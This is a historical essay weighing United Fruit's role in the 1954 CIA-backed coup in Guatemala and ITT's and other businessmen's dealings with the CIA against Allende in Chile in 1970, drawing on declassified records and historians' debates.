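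At the meeting on 8 October, Miller recalled saying in July that providing arms was too risky but that he had no objection to money. He had also said that a large American company needed almost as much protection as the U.S. government, because South Americans made no distinction between the two. He seems to have meant protection from exposure, which suggests that he knew a company was involved. Bruce then disapproved of "the entire deal". The State Department officials also said they were surprised that someone was "again mixing up in a Central American revolution", and warned the CIA against using "it" as a go-between. The censors cut the name, but "it" points to an organisation and "again" to one with a history in the region's politics, a description that fits United Fruit.

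Smith partly complied. He let King send the arms to the CIA's own site and approved $15,000 for Castillo Armas to support his men while standing them down. Seekford, a CIA officer working with the rebels, reported in *Memorandum From Jacob R. Seekford* that on 27 October Castillo Armas said he was watching "many months of hard work vanish" and immediately began talking about finding other backers.

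Seekford and his colleagues dealt with the rebels in the name of "the Group", which the glossary in the State Department volume identifies as a CIA cover organisation. The Group appears throughout the later papers as a body of Americans paying for the movement, so it is easy to mistake it for United Fruit.

The movement they were supporting was violent and prone to exaggeration. General Trujillo of the Dominican Republic offered arms, planes and money if Castillo Armas would have four Dominican exiles in Guatemala killed, and Castillo Armas agreed that the killings would take place on the day of the invasion. In December 1952 an associate of Castillo Armas told the CIA that squads in Guatemala City were ready to kill the country's leading political and military figures. He also said that more than 12,000 civilians, nearly all unarmed, were standing by across the country, but only about 480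 men took part in the invasion eighteen months later.

### How PBSUCCESS worked

After PBFORTUNE, the rebels planned to revolt in April 1953. A separate group revolted first, in the town of Salamá, but failed, and one of Castillo Armas's main supporters was among those arrested afterward. In September the CIA judged that his plan had little or no chance if launched immediately, but that four to six months of work could raise the odds to 80 percent.

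A State Department source note dates the authorisation of the CIA's new operation, PBSUCCESS, to a meeting of the Psychological Strategy Board, a government committee, on 12 August 1953. The CIA ran it from a headquarters in Florida and set up training sites in Nicaragua. A radio station, also in Nicaragua, began broadcasting against Árbenz on 1 May 1954. Aircraft dropped leaflets over Guatemala. Another branch, the K-Program, tried to persuade Guatemalan officers to change sides.

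The K-Program mattered most, because the CIA did not expect Castillo Armas to defeat the Guatemalan army. According to a draft memo of 1 June 1954 in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, Guatemala, 1952-1954*, the basic idea was that the army itself "must move against the regime". The invasion, broadcasts and sabotage were all ways of getting it to do so. The drafter proposed trying to get the officers to act through leaflets, sabotage and possibly assassination if the invasion proved too hard to organise. State Department and CIA officials also agreed that week to leave the oil companies alone for the time being. They hoped attacks on selected installations would make suppliers less willing to ship petrol to Guatemala.

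Castillo Armas was poorly suited to winning over officers. A CIA man working on defections in Guatemala City, known by the pseudonym Graham Page, wrote on 1 June that several senior commanders detested Castillo Armas and regarded his venture as a foreign invasion. His involvement made them more likely to defend Árbenz. Page thought only the "manifest threat of United States intervention" could change their minds. The CIA could then offer them an easy way out, promising that no marines would land if they overthrew Árbenz and took power themselves.

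Page's forecast was close to what happened. Douglas Kraft, a historian quoted in The Foreign Service Journal, writes that Árbenz knew the invaders were weak and trusted the army to beat them. The rebels met fierce resistance at Zacapa and Puerto Barrios and stalled. The CIA jammed Guatemalan radio and broadcast invented reports of a rebel advance, while its planes strafed streets in the capital and dropped small bombs. Eisenhower wrote in his memoir that he agreed to replace aircraft the rebels had lost. None of this destroyed the army, but senior officers began to fear that the United States would invade if they defeated Castillo Armas.

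On 27 June the army's chief of staff, Colonel Carlos Enrique Díaz, discussed terms with the American ambassador, Peurifoy, before going to see Árbenz. Peurifoy (1954) reports in his telegram that Díaz asked whether the United States objected to any cabinet members and promised to telephone after seeing the president. Árbenz resigned that day.

The officers expected to keep power for themselves, as in Page's scheme. Díaz was president for about a day, and then Colonel Elfego Monzón led a junta. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the aftermath records that the CIA's station in Guatemala strongly favored Castillo Armas over the junta, though the agency's Florida headquarters told it on 6 July to leave politics to the ambassador. Castillo Armas became head of the junta two days later. He had done little to defeat the army, and he owed his position largely to American support.

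### What the company did in 1953 and 1954

At the end of January 1954, the Guatemalan government published a White Paper on the plot, with copies of captured letters, charging that United Fruit had supplied arms to the rebels. The State Department refused to "dignify" the charges. Toriello questioned John Foster Dulles's impartiality in a May conversation with Peurifoy and, according to the College of Wooster summary, also told him that American interests were paying for Castillo Armas's troops. Toriello apparently did not know that the CIA was involved.

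The State Department's public dismissal is weak evidence that the White Paper was wrong, because the CIA knew that much of it was right. The CIA's Florida headquarters reported that the paper exposed "numerous operational details", including training sites and old military plans. The agency considered ridiculing it as another story that made United Fruit a scapegoat, or inventing a story about flying saucers to push it out of the news. But the accuracy of the paper's other claims does not prove its charge against the company. When CIA officers reviewed the leaks to find out who was responsible, they listed an arms shipment, camps, radio stations and a false passport, but did not mention United Fruit. Toriello may also have seen money from the CIA's cover group and assumed that it came from the company.

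In the published CIA papers from 1954, the company appears mostly as a nuisance. That spring the State Department had formally taken up the company's claim for its expropriated land. On 2 June Tracy Barnes, a senior CIA officer writing under a pseudonym, complained that the timing was "unfortunate" for PBSUCCESS because it supported Guatemala's argument that Washington was acting for big business. He wanted the company or the State Department to offer international arbitration, to remove the claim from the dispute between the two governments.

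The CIA had the rebels' radio criticise United Fruit. Its *Telegram From the Central Intelligence Agency to Operation PBSUCCESS Headquarters in Florida* (1954), sent on the night before Árbenz resigned, asked for "one more adverse reference" to the company. Guatemalans had noticed that Castillo Armas never attacked United Fruit and concluded that he must be acting for it. The telegram suggested saying that a new government would not tolerate the company's "reactionary outmoded tactics". The next day, Peurifoy likewise insisted to Díaz that he did not represent individual companies.

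The rebels' broadcasts criticising United Fruit prove little by themselves, because an agency hiding a corporate partner would also want the rebels to criticise it in public. A private conversation from February 1954 is better evidence. A CIA officer asked one of the rebels' political leaders how he would deal with United Fruit's demand for its land. The leader implied that returning what Árbenz had taken would be almost impossible, and that he might offer the company undeveloped land elsewhere. The officer did not press him, and promised that the Group would not interfere in how Guatemala was governed. If the company had been a full partner in the operation, someone would probably have insisted on better terms. The leader's name is secret, but he spoke of the Junta, the rebels' political organisation, as his own. The volume's glossary lists Córdova Cerna, United Fruit's lawyer, as the Junta's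 head, so he may well have been the leader in this conversation.

The CIA also needed the company less in 1954 than in 1952. In 1952 the agency had been working without clear permission from the State Department and had looked for private clients to provide money and ships. By 1954 it was supplying the aircraft, training and radio itself. The State Department's *Index* to the Guatemala volume lists only six of the 287 documents under the company's part in PBSUCCESS. Corcoran still appears in one of them, from June 1954.

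The censors may have hidden more evidence of United Fruit's involvement. According to the State Department's *Preface*, they withheld two documents entirely and made small cuts, mostly of names and places, in 190 others. Even a small cut could hide the name of a shipowner or paymaster. But they left the company's name in many places, including the report that it had offered Castillo Armas aid.

Gedda concludes in The Foreign Service Journal that there is no proof against the company. That is fair for 1954, if proof means a document showing that the operation used United Fruit's money, men or ships, but it is misleading about how the operation began. When the CIA filed the authorisation of August 1953, a senior official instructed King to make the records show that the newly approved project was the same as PBSUCCESS, "formerly PBFORTUNE". The agency thus treated the 1954 coup as a continuation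 of the project for which Corcoran had sought its help in 1952. It also kept the two leaders Corcoran had recommended, one of whom was United Fruit's lawyer.

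## Was the 1954 coup carried out for the company?

United Fruit's lobbyist helped start the 1952 plot, but that does not make the company the reason for the 1954 coup. The claim that the coup was "for" United Fruit could mean three things. The first is that Washington would have left Árbenz alone if the company had not been in Guatemala, and the evidence for this is weak. The second is that the company got the planning started, for which the evidence is mixed. The third is that the company's long quarrel with the government led American officials to see Árbenz as an enemy, and the evidence for this is fairly good.

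The American and Guatemalan governments had each made a public case about United Fruit's role before the fighting ended. On 8 June 1954 John Foster Dulles told reporters that the Communist problem would remain even "if they gave a gold piece for every banana". Nineteen days later Árbenz resigned in a speech that, as The Foreign Service Journal quotes it, said his government's crime was a land reform that affected United Fruit.

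### The historians' debate

The historian Stephen Streeter surveyed the debate in a 2000 essay on the website History Cooperative. In the 1950s, American scholars such as Daniel James and Ronald Schneider argued that the US government had judged the Communist threat correctly. Árbenz's supporters, whose books sold far better in Latin America, blamed American corporations. By the 1970s, many American academics had adopted a similar view. The political scientist Suzanne Jonas described an "intervention lobby" in which United Fruit's directors, banks and law firms tied the company to the New York and Boston families that dominated foreign policy. Her theory is hard to test because almost any senior official of the time had some connection to a large bank or law firm.

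Schlesinger and Kinzer's *Bitter Fruit* (1982) brought the case against United Fruit to a wide audience. They called the company's role "decisive" and argued that the Eisenhower administration would probably have ignored Guatemala if United Fruit had not exaggerated the Communist threat. Their evidence was the company's publicity campaign, its many ties to officials, and a report that Allen Dulles had promised a senior figure at United Fruit that any new government would protect the company's interests.

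Streeter considers much of this evidence selective and circumstantial. The promise is also hard to reconcile with the February 1954 conversation in which a rebel leader told a CIA officer that returning the company's land would be almost impossible, and the officer did not object. Richard Bissell, a senior CIA official on PBSUCCESS, recalled never hearing Allen Dulles discuss United Fruit's interests. But in July 1952 Dulles had discussed with a go-between how much some unnamed business clients stood to gain from a coup.

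Richard Immerman's *The CIA in Guatemala*, published at about the same time, was the first account of the operation based on archives. Immerman agreed that Árbenz was not a Soviet threat but did not think lobbying explained the coup. In his view, American officials confused nationalism with communism and failed to see that Árbenz was a "middle-class reformer" who wanted land reform partly to keep communism from spreading.

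Noam Chomsky objected that Immerman had missed the root cause. Imperial leaders, he wrote, "come to believe the propaganda they produce" to justify serving powerful interests at home. This is a fair warning that sincere officials may still be working for someone else's benefit, but it makes the dispute very hard to settle, because a private fear of communism then counts as evidence of business influence just as much as a private concern for United Fruit would. The historian Ronald Pruessen objected more modestly that Immerman's idea of anticommunism was too broad, and asked which mix of strategic, economic and psychological motives lay behind it.

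Many of these historians had worked only from American documents. For *Shattered Hope* (1991), Gleijeses also interviewed Árbenz's widow and leading Guatemalan Communists. He blamed no single "convenient villain". According to History Cooperative, he found that Árbenz enacted the land reform because he sympathised with the Communists. José Manuel Fortuny, the Communist party's former leader, told him that the party wanted local committees to run the reform in order to gradually radicalise the peasants, and that Árbenz agreed to help. The party also asked Moscow for advice and aid, but Moscow was not interested.

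These findings weaken the case against the company. Schlesinger, Kinzer and Immerman all thought Washington had misjudged Árbenz, so they had to explain the mistake. Schlesinger and Kinzer blamed the company's publicity, and Immerman blamed Cold War thinking. If Árbenz really was close to the Communists, officials did not need United Fruit to tell them so. Officials were still wrong about Moscow, and they probably overestimated the party, which had at most four thousand members in a country of three million.

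American intelligence analysts worried more about what the land reform would do in the countryside than about United Fruit's losses. A May 1953 estimate predicted that the reform would "mobilize the hitherto inert peasantry" behind the government and let the Communists organize peasants "as they have organized other workers". This is probably the best argument for Gleijeses's conclusion. Only a little over a quarter of the redistributed land came from United Fruit. If Árbenz had exempted the company, the local committees would still have handed out the rest, and the analysts would have had nearly as much to fear.

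But officials did not entirely separate the two worries. Late in 1953 a State Department official warned that the reform might inspire people in Honduras and El Salvador, where a "victorious struggle against the upper classes and large foreign enterprises" would appeal strongly. United Fruit was the best-known large foreign enterprise in Honduras.

Cullather also considered security the main motive. He concluded that the CIA, rather than the company, had persuaded the State Department to pay attention to Guatemala. The CIA hired him in 1992, gave him full access to its archives, and planned to train covert operators with his history, so he had little reason to make the operation look respectable to the public. The main weakness of his history is that it relies on CIA files, which are a poor guide to what United Fruit's managers were doing on their own.

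By 2000 Streeter considered the claim that United Fruit had masterminded the coup untenable. He asked why, if the company was so important, the declassified files held so little evidence of its influence when nobody had any reason left to protect it. The question is a good one, but he was writing three years before the State Department published the volume containing the CIA's chronology of Corcoran's approach in 1952. The company had not opened its own archives at the time either, and censors still withhold the names of the people at the agency's earliest meetings on Guatemala.

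Popular accounts have mostly kept to the older view. EBSCO's reference entry is titled *United Fruit Company Instigates a Coup in Guatemala*. The London Review of Books' *no bananas today* credits *Bitter Fruit* with showing that many of the men behind the coup held United Fruit stock or hoped for a seat on its board, although the evidence for the shareholdings is thin. Moulton (2023), in *Anti-Communist Bananas*, observed that podcasts, online articles and TED videos still focus overwhelmingly on whether and how the company contributed to Washington's decision.

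### The delayed antitrust suit

In 1953 the Justice Department wanted to sue United Fruit. It accused the company of fixing prices, dividing up the American market, dumping bananas to hurt competitors, and reserving cargo space it did not use so that rivals could not ship their fruit. The National Security Council's planning board advised against a suit "regardless of the merits" in a report of 1 June 1953, which the College of Wooster excerpts on its website. The board thought branding the company a lawbreaker would "appear to justify Arbenz' position completely" and strengthen him. The council had the department hold off for a year on national security grounds.

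The board did this to deny the Árbenz government an argument, not to spare United Fruit for its own sake, though the company did benefit. Two months later, the CIA got approval to overthrow that government.

The year ran out in June 1954, and the council took up the suit again on the 17th, the day before the invasion. According to the minutes, the Justice Department had been discussing a consent decree with the company, a settlement in which a firm accepts limits on its conduct that a court can enforce. United Fruit insisted it had broken no law and refused to consider a decree unless the government first revealed its evidence.

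Charles Wilson, the secretary of defense, doubted that this was the time to sue. Eisenhower thought the suit should go ahead if the company had violated the law. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, agreed, but his brother Allen wanted to wait about a month. With a little more time, Allen said, the Central American states "would do Justice's job for it". He seems to have meant that their governments would curb the company themselves. The college's commentary attributes Allen's worry about timing to John Foster, which makes the secretary of state look more protective of United Fruit than he was in the minutes.

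It is hard to believe that the president, his secretary of state and the head of the CIA were invading Guatemala on United Fruit's behalf. On the eve of the invasion, the president and secretary of state were ready to take the company to court, and the head of the CIA objected only to the date of the suit. The administration let the suit proceed soon after the coup.

The minutes are weaker evidence against the broader view that Washington was defending American investment. The suit was about how United Fruit sold bananas in the United States. A government can want both to break a monopoly at home and to stop a foreign state from taking American-owned land at $2.54 an acre. John Foster Dulles hoped the suit would make people in Central America less suspicious of American motives, which would have helped Washington whether or not it was defending American investment.

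### Ambassador Peurifoy's advice

Peurifoy's telegram of 24 May 1954, in which he advised the State Department to "play down" the fruit company problem, looks more damaging. The problem was real, and the company's claim was part of American policy. In spring 1953 John Moors Cabot had handed Toriello a formal note about the expropriated land. A State Department memorandum in the College of Wooster collection, written after the seizure at Tiquisate, lists United Fruit first under the heading "American Interests Under Attack" and calls it "a prime target of the leftist Government coalition".

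Peurifoy had given much the same advice five months earlier. In a telegram of 17 December 1953, also in the College of Wooster collection, he wrote that he saw no alternative to making it harder for Árbenz to stay in power. He recommended more anticommunist propaganda inside Guatemala and told the department to "avoid emphasis on fruit company problems".

Peurifoy had a six-hour dinner meeting with Árbenz the night before. The UMBC Center for History Education reprints part of his report. Árbenz said the real dispute was between United Fruit and his government. He complained that the company paid about $150,000 a year toward a national budget of $70 million and that it dominated the American press. Peurifoy interrupted to say they should deal with the Communists first. He also told Árbenz that United Fruit was a fairly small corporation by American standards. Peurifoy concluded, "If Arbenz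 is not a Communist, he will certainly do until one comes along."

Peurifoy was writing for his own government, so he had little need to disguise a concern for the company. He did have that concern, and the same report warns that Guatemala would sooner or later force the large American interest out completely. But he ranked this below communism, both when speaking to Árbenz and in his reports to Washington. The college's editors are right that in May 1954 he wanted to hide an economic interest, though they go too far if they mean that it was his main concern.

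In his telegram of 24 May, he also left open whether the Guatemalans were sincere, writing that they "either believe or wish to make Latin America believe" that Washington's real concern was United Fruit. After six hours with Árbenz, he had good reason to think they believed it.

### The CIA telegram of 27 June

A few hours before Árbenz resigned, Frank Wisner, who ran the CIA's covert operations, wrote in a draft that United Fruit "simply does not figure in this thing at all". He described the stakes as whether Moscow would gain a command post close to the Panama Canal, rather than the company's dividends.

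The telegram was part of a press campaign, so it is nearly worthless as evidence of motive. As printed in the State Department volume, it opens with complaints about press coverage, including an Agence France Presse report that newspapers had picked up across Europe, mainly in Scandinavia. Wisner wanted an intermediary to give Fernand Moulier nine points for the French agency to use. He wanted the points to look like a private message from someone with "unofficial access to facts", and he wanted the agency not to name a source.

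Several of the other points were false or misleading. Wisner described "an actual Guatemalan uprising" and left out the CIA, which had armed the rebels and supplied their planes. He claimed that Moscow was directing the Guatemalan Communists "literally on an hourly basis", but according to Gleijeses they could hardly get Moscow's attention.

Wisner also predicted that Castillo Armas would soon announce his "private determination" to stop United Fruit from getting away with its old labor policies. Less than eight hours later, the CIA itself requested such a statement. Its Florida headquarters passed on an urgent recommendation from Washington that Castillo Armas "emphatically declare independence from UFCO". It also supplied the themes, including a smaller role for foreign capital and an end to "obsolete colonialism".

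The same day, the Florida headquarters suggested that George Meany, the president of the American Federation of Labor, issue a statement offering to help a new anticommunist government. The headquarters noted that one advantage would be to weaken claims that United Fruit was behind the rebels.

The denial may still be true. Wisner may well have believed it, and it is largely consistent with the council minutes and Peurifoy's reports, which carry more weight than the telegram because nobody wrote them for a journalist. The telegram is better evidence of how dangerous the CIA thought any link to the company was. The same fear had already affected the choice of rebel leader. According to History Cooperative, PBSUCCESS officers ruled out Juan Córdova Cerna because his work as United Fruit's lawyer might support charges of banana imperialism. They preferred Castillo Armas, who had no clear political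 philosophy beyond anticommunism and seemed easier to direct.

### Cause, planning and perception

Probably no American official would have called off the invasion if Guatemala had paid United Fruit's claim of $15.8 million in full in the spring of 1954. Even Tracy Barnes, the CIA officer who wanted the claim sent to arbitration, saw arbitration as a way to make the coup easier to defend. Adolf Berle, a State Department troubleshooter for Latin America, told the Costa Rican leader José Figueres that Washington had expected protection for American rights, including United Fruit's, but that the company's interests "were secondary to the main interests".

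It is harder to say what would have happened if the company had never come to Guatemala. Fortuny thought it would have made no difference: "They would have overthrown us even if we had grown no bananas." Writers on the coup often quote him, but he knew only his own party's plans and could only guess at Eisenhower's thinking. Guatemalan politics would also have been different without the company. Many of the "other workers" whom the Communists had already organized must have worked for United Fruit, the largest employer, and its hold on the railway and the main port had made foreign business an easy target for any reformer.

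Streeter infers that Árbenz would probably have lost power even without Washington's help. The historian Jim Handy found that many army officers disliked the land reform, and plotting against Árbenz had begun by early 1954. Streeter's inference may be too confident, since the officers who abandoned Árbenz in June feared an American invasion. But if Streeter is right, United Fruit's influence in Washington explains even less of the outcome.

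The company was involved early in the planning, but nobody has shown that it was first. The State Department's *Sources*, the guide to the archives behind the Guatemala volume, dates the first consideration of PBFORTUNE to 1951, before Corcoran made his approach on behalf of the rebels in 1952. But the State Department stopped that operation, and the Eisenhower administration made its own decision in August 1953, three months after the intelligence estimate on the land reform.

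United Fruit had more effect on how officials understood Guatemala. Gleijeses considers the company's troubles a side issue by 1954, but he accepts that it could influence Washington in the 1940s, when American diplomats knew almost nothing about the region. The company's influence shrank as the embassy learned more. But officials still treated its quarrel with the Guatemalan government as a sign of where the country was heading, and the company encouraged them to. According to the London Review of Books, its publicist Edmund Whitman made a film called *Why the Kremlin Hates Bananas* in 1953.

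Toriello encountered this thinking when he met Eisenhower and Cabot in January 1954. According to Cabot's record, in the College of Wooster collection, Toriello brought out "a little map of Guatemala" to show the company's control of the ports and railways. Cabot replied by pointing to Communists in government posts, especially in the National Agrarian Department, which administered the land reform that Toriello saw as a remedy for the company's power.

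The historian Stephen Rabe suspects that separating strategic from economic motives means drawing "distinctions without differences". He has a point about men like Cabot and Peurifoy, who saw pressure on an American company as one of the things Communists did. But the difference would have mattered to Árbenz. If Washington had mainly wanted compensation for United Fruit, he could have tried to settle the dispute by paying it. To satisfy officials who feared the land reform itself, he would probably have had to give up his Communist allies and the reform, which was the main achievement of his presidency.

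## What did ITT do to keep Allende from taking office in 1970?

In 1964 a group of American businessmen in Chile offered the US government $1.5 million to spend covertly on keeping Allende out of the presidency. The 303 Committee, as the 40 Committee was then called, refused the money. According to the Church Committee, the 303 Committee's members decided that such offers were "neither a secure way nor an honorable way of doing business".

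The government could refuse the companies' money because the CIA was already paying for more than half of Eduardo Frei's campaign against Allende. Officials did not want to spend it for them, although the CIA did give some of its own money to Frei's party through a businessman, disguised as a private donation.

John McCone, who ran the CIA in 1964, was on ITT's board by 1970. He told Harold Geneen, the company's chairman, about the government's 1964 spending and the companies' offer. It is unclear whether he added that the committee had turned the offer down.

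### Companies ask for help with the 1970 election

The Nixon administration planned a smaller effort for 1970. In March the 40 Committee decided not to support any candidate and approved only "spoiling" operations, mostly propaganda against Allende. Most officials expected the conservative Jorge Alessandri to win anyway, and the State Department worried about what would happen if Chileans found out.

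American companies wanted more. In April the chairman of Anaconda, the copper company, asked Charles Meyer, the assistant secretary of state for Latin America, for government help for Alessandri. According to *Why Did the U.S. Government Not Take More Vigorous Political Action Measures*, a White House review written after the election, Meyer replied that he was saddened that an American company should propose "gross intervention in the political affairs of another country". Edward Korry, the American ambassador in Santiago, also opposed it. He thought any large sum from the United States would be "as discreet as a moon launch".

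Korry did not object to business money as such, though he objected to helping Alessandri and to Anaconda's judgment. In June he asked Washington for a bigger campaign against Allende. In *Backchannel Message From the Ambassador to Chile*, his own chronology of these months, Korry says he reported that American businessmen in Chile had started raising money for anti-Allende propaganda, and that a Chilean group had pledged matching funds. The State Department wanted to know who the Americans were and whether they had ties to the Council for Latin America, which it considered indiscreet.

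Donald Kendall, the head of PepsiCo and a close friend of Nixon, also lobbied for Alessandri. In April 1969 Kissinger had told the 40 Committee that a friend of "higher authority", the usual euphemism for the president, was urging help for Alessandri. The minutes do not name the friend, who could well have been Kendall. In June 1970 Kendall argued for giving Alessandri's campaign a lot of money. Richard Helms, the CIA's director, told Kissinger that the agency was worried about "pouring money" into it because Alessandri's organisation was too diffuse to use it well. On 27 June the committee approved another $300,000 for spoiling operations but still approved nothing for Alessandri.

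### ITT's money and the CIA's advice

In July a CIA officer in Santiago met representatives of ITT to discuss the election. He told them that Alessandri could use financial help, and the CIA station suggested a man who could get money to the campaign securely. Soon after, McCone telephoned Helms, and on 16 July Geneen met William Broe, who ran the CIA's Western Hemisphere Division.

*Chile* (Warren, 1978), a summary by the head of the CIA's Latin America Division, has the most detail on this meeting. Geneen said ITT had already decided to support Alessandri. He asked whether the CIA would collect money from ITT and other American firms and pass it on, or, failing that, advise him how to do it. He also thought the US government should be involved in the election because it had guaranteed an investment in Chile, presumably ITT's own, against loss. Broe said the CIA could not take or carry the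 money but would look into ways to get funds into the country. He added that the US government was not backing anyone but was "most anxious Allende not be elected".

The CIA then helped ITT set up two channels for its money. It confirmed that the man the station had suggested was reliable, and ITT used him to pass funds to the Alessandri campaign. For the National Party, the conservative party behind Alessandri, the CIA recommended using two of its own Chilean assets, who were already receiving agency money for the spoiling operations. At least $350,000 from ITT reached Allende's opponents, $250,000 for the campaign and $100,000 for the party. Other American companies gave about the same amount. The CIA learned of those payments but did not help with them.

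These were large sums for this election. The CIA spent between $800,000 and $1 million, and American companies together gave almost as much. By the CIA's estimate, Cuba gave Allende's campaign about $350,000, the same as ITT gave the other side. But the companies probably got little for their money. A June paper for the 40 Committee had described Alessandri's staff as inexperienced people who wasted what they had. Alessandri lost to Allende by about 40,000 votes out of almost three million.

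By helping ITT support Alessandri, the CIA also contradicted the government's policy. The State Department had agreed to the spoiling operations on condition that they not become a way of supporting him, and had told Korry that it would suspend them if they did. The Church Committee asked whether the agency had any authority to help ITT in this way, but did not answer. The station chief told Korry about the advice on funding Alessandri but not about the help with the National Party money, perhaps because he expected Korry to object. The CIA could still say that it had followed the 1964 decision not to take company money, since it never took ITT's money into its own accounts. But one reason for that decision was that such deals were insecure, and passing a company's money through two CIA assets was hardly more secure.

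### The million dollars

Everyone agrees that ITT offered the government $1 million. They disagree about when it did so and what the money was for.

The Church Committee dates the offer to the weeks after Geneen's meeting with Broe and says the money was for Alessandri's campaign. According to the Michigan Daily (1973), however, McCone told a Senate subcommittee in March 1973 that Geneen had mentioned a million dollars "in support of any U.S. government plan" against Allende. A CIA cable sent after the hearing summarises the purpose as helping the opposition before the second round, when Congress would choose between Allende and Alessandri. That would put the offer after the popular vote of 4 September.

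The next day Edward Gerrity, ITT's head of public relations, testified that the million was for low-cost housing, farming and other public projects, and that the company had hoped it would win Allende's friendship. This is hard to believe, because ITT had just spent $350,000 trying to defeat Allende, and a company that wanted his friendship would have made the offer to him.

The simplest explanation is that ITT made two offers. *Chile: The Balanced View*, a collection of articles on the Allende years, follows the 1973 hearings in describing a July offer, which the CIA rejected, and another in September. According to Warren, Geneen offered Broe money for a candidate in July but did not name a sum. The million dollars McCone remembered would then have been offered in September, when there was no longer a campaign to fund, and the Church Committee's staff may have treated the two offers as one.

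ITT was talking to the White House by mid-September 1970. A company memo of 14 September, reprinted in *ITT in Chile*, describes a conversation in which Jack Neal of ITT told Viron Vaky, Kissinger's adviser on Latin America, that Geneen was deeply concerned about Chile because of ITT's "heavy investment" there and the threat to the hemisphere. According to the article in *Chile: The Balanced View*, the officials who heard the September offer did not pass it on to Kissinger. None of the official accounts suggests that anyone accepted it.

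### Who made the first move?

Three official bodies have said who started the cooperation between ITT and the CIA, and they do not agree.

| | Subcommittee on Multinational Corporations, 1973 | Church Committee, 1975 | Warren for the CIA, 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move | ITT's highest officials went to the CIA | A CIA officer in Santiago told ITT that Alessandri needed money; McCone's call came next | ITT, when McCone telephoned Helms |
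| ITT's offer | McCone testified to $1 million for stopping Allende in Congress | $1 million for Alessandri, after the July meeting | Money for Alessandri in July, no sum given |
| The CIA's part | Refused ITT's money | Refused the money but advised on two secret channels, one using CIA assets | Refused the money but took "an advisory role" |

The subcommittee was the hardest on ITT. Its report, *International Telephone and Telegraph Company and Chile, 1970-71* (1973), concluded that the company's leaders had tried to draw the CIA into a plan "covertly to manipulate the outcome" of Chile's election. The Harvard Crimson's *The Discreet Lies of ITT*, which quotes this verdict, argues that the senators would have gone further if the hearings had produced more hard evidence. The senators also knew little about the CIA's part. During the hearings, one told the Monroe News-Star that the panel was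 satisfied, for the time being, that the agency and ITT had only exchanged information. The Church Committee showed two years later that this was untrue.

Both ITT and the CIA had reasons to say that the other had approached it first. ITT was claiming $92 million from the U.S. government for the loss of its Chilean telephone company. According to *Exclusive Report*, a 1973 news report, the government would not have to pay if ITT had provoked Chile, so it was much better for ITT to have been responding to a CIA request. The CIA did not want Congress to think that it asked corporations for money.

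Warren is right that McCone's call led to the meeting with Broe, but he leaves out the earlier conversation in Santiago. His claim that the CIA did not serve as a "funding channel" for the National Party is also misleading, because two CIA assets helped move the money. The Church Committee's account is probably the best of the three, since it drew on the CIA's own documents and reported things that embarrassed both the agency and ITT. Even so, a remark in Santiago that Alessandri needed money was not quite a request for it. Geneen told Broe that ITT had already made up its mind, and both ITT and the CIA seem to have needed little persuading.

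### Kendall, Edwards and Nixon's order

A different group of businessmen reached Nixon. Agustín Edwards owned *El Mercurio*, Chile's leading newspaper. In an interview in *New declassified document* (Sepulveda, 2023), Peter Kornbluh, a historian of the American intervention, says that after Allende came first in the vote, Edwards went to the American embassy and demanded that it stop him. Korry did not give Edwards the answer he wanted, so Edwards left for Washington.

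Kendall arranged the introductions. On 12 September Helms told Kissinger by telephone that Kendall was bringing Edwards up from Argentina. In the transcript, *Telcon Helms/Kissinger* (1970), Kissinger complains that his "moronic people" had put Kendall off when he tried to reach him.

Helms met the two men in a Washington hotel on 14 September, at Kissinger's request. The CIA's record of the conversation, *Discussion of Chilean Political Situation* (Millian, 1970), covers the chances of a vote in Congress against Allende, but most of it is about which commanders in each of the armed services might act, and when. One speaker, whose name the censors removed, said that the key to a coup was getting General Carlos Prats to move, which would mean "neutralizing Schneider". General René Schneider, the army's commander, had said that the military would support the constitution. Edwards later testified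 to a Chilean judge that nobody had discussed a coup. But the National Security Archive's *Agustín Edwards Eastman* (2017), an obituary based on declassified papers, identifies him as the man who gave the CIA this information about the officers.

At eight the next morning Edwards had breakfast at the White House with Kendall, Kissinger and John Mitchell, the attorney general. At 9:15 he met the president in the Oval Office. Historians had long known that Kissinger tried to arrange this meeting, but they could not show that it took place until an entry from the president's internal agenda came out in 2023. There is no record of what the two men said. But the National Security Archive (2020), a research institute in Washington, dated the breakfast to the 14th, and Millian also says Kissinger and Mitchell saw the visitors before Helms did, so there may have been two meetings.

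That afternoon Nixon called in Helms, Kissinger and Mitchell. In a twenty-minute meeting, he ordered the CIA to keep Allende from taking power. Helms's handwritten notes include "1 in 10 chance, perhaps, but save Chile" and "make the economy scream". Nixon gave Helms 48 hours to produce a plan and at least $10 million, and told him to keep the embassy out of it.

Helms testified that he had the impression Nixon called the meeting because Edwards was in Washington and Kendall had told Nixon what Edwards was saying. Helms was in the room, so his testimony is good evidence about the timing, but it is weaker evidence that Edwards and Kendall changed the president's mind. American officials had been studying a coup since August, when they drafted a secret annex titled "Extreme Option: Overthrow Allende". On 8 September Kissinger asked the embassy for a "cold blooded assessment" of a military coup.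 The next day Broe told the station in Santiago to contact Chilean officers who could carry one out. On the 12th, before Edwards had arrived, Kissinger told Helms that "we will not let Chile go down the drain".

The visitors probably sped up a decision that was already close. They also gave Nixon and Kissinger a reason to ignore their own staff, most of whom thought a coup would fail or the United States would get caught. Vaky had written to Kissinger on the 14th that it was hard to argue that Allende was "a mortal threat to the U.S.," but Edwards, an important Chilean, disagreed.

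The CIA kept questioning Edwards after Nixon gave the order. On 18 September Edwards passed on what the officers wanted before they would act, including weapons, fuel, money from abroad and a promise that Washington would not shun them afterwards, as critics of the Greek military government had shunned it. Kendall and Edwards came much closer to proposing a coup than anyone at ITT is known to have done.

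### Track I and the request of 29 September

From mid-September, the effort to stop Allende ran on two tracks. Track I consisted of the measures that the 40 Committee approved. On September 15, Nixon ordered Track II, a secret attempt to start a military coup.

Track I began with a plan to use the constitution. Congress would elect Alessandri, who had promised to resign at once. That would force a new election, in which Frei, who could not serve two terms in a row, would be free to run again. The committee set aside $250,000 for Korry to use on the plan, and the only use anyone discussed was bribing congressmen. Officials soon saw that bribery would not work and never spent the money. The CIA also sent a man to assure Frei of twice the support he had received in 1964 and to offer to resettle him abroad if the plan failed. Frei refused to interfere with the vote.

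The CIA meanwhile tried to frighten Chileans with predictions of economic collapse. By its own incomplete count, it was responsible for 726 articles, broadcasts and similar items in Latin America and Europe over six weeks. Its briefing of *Time* magazine in Washington also changed the thrust of a cover story whose correspondent had believed Allende's promises of moderation.

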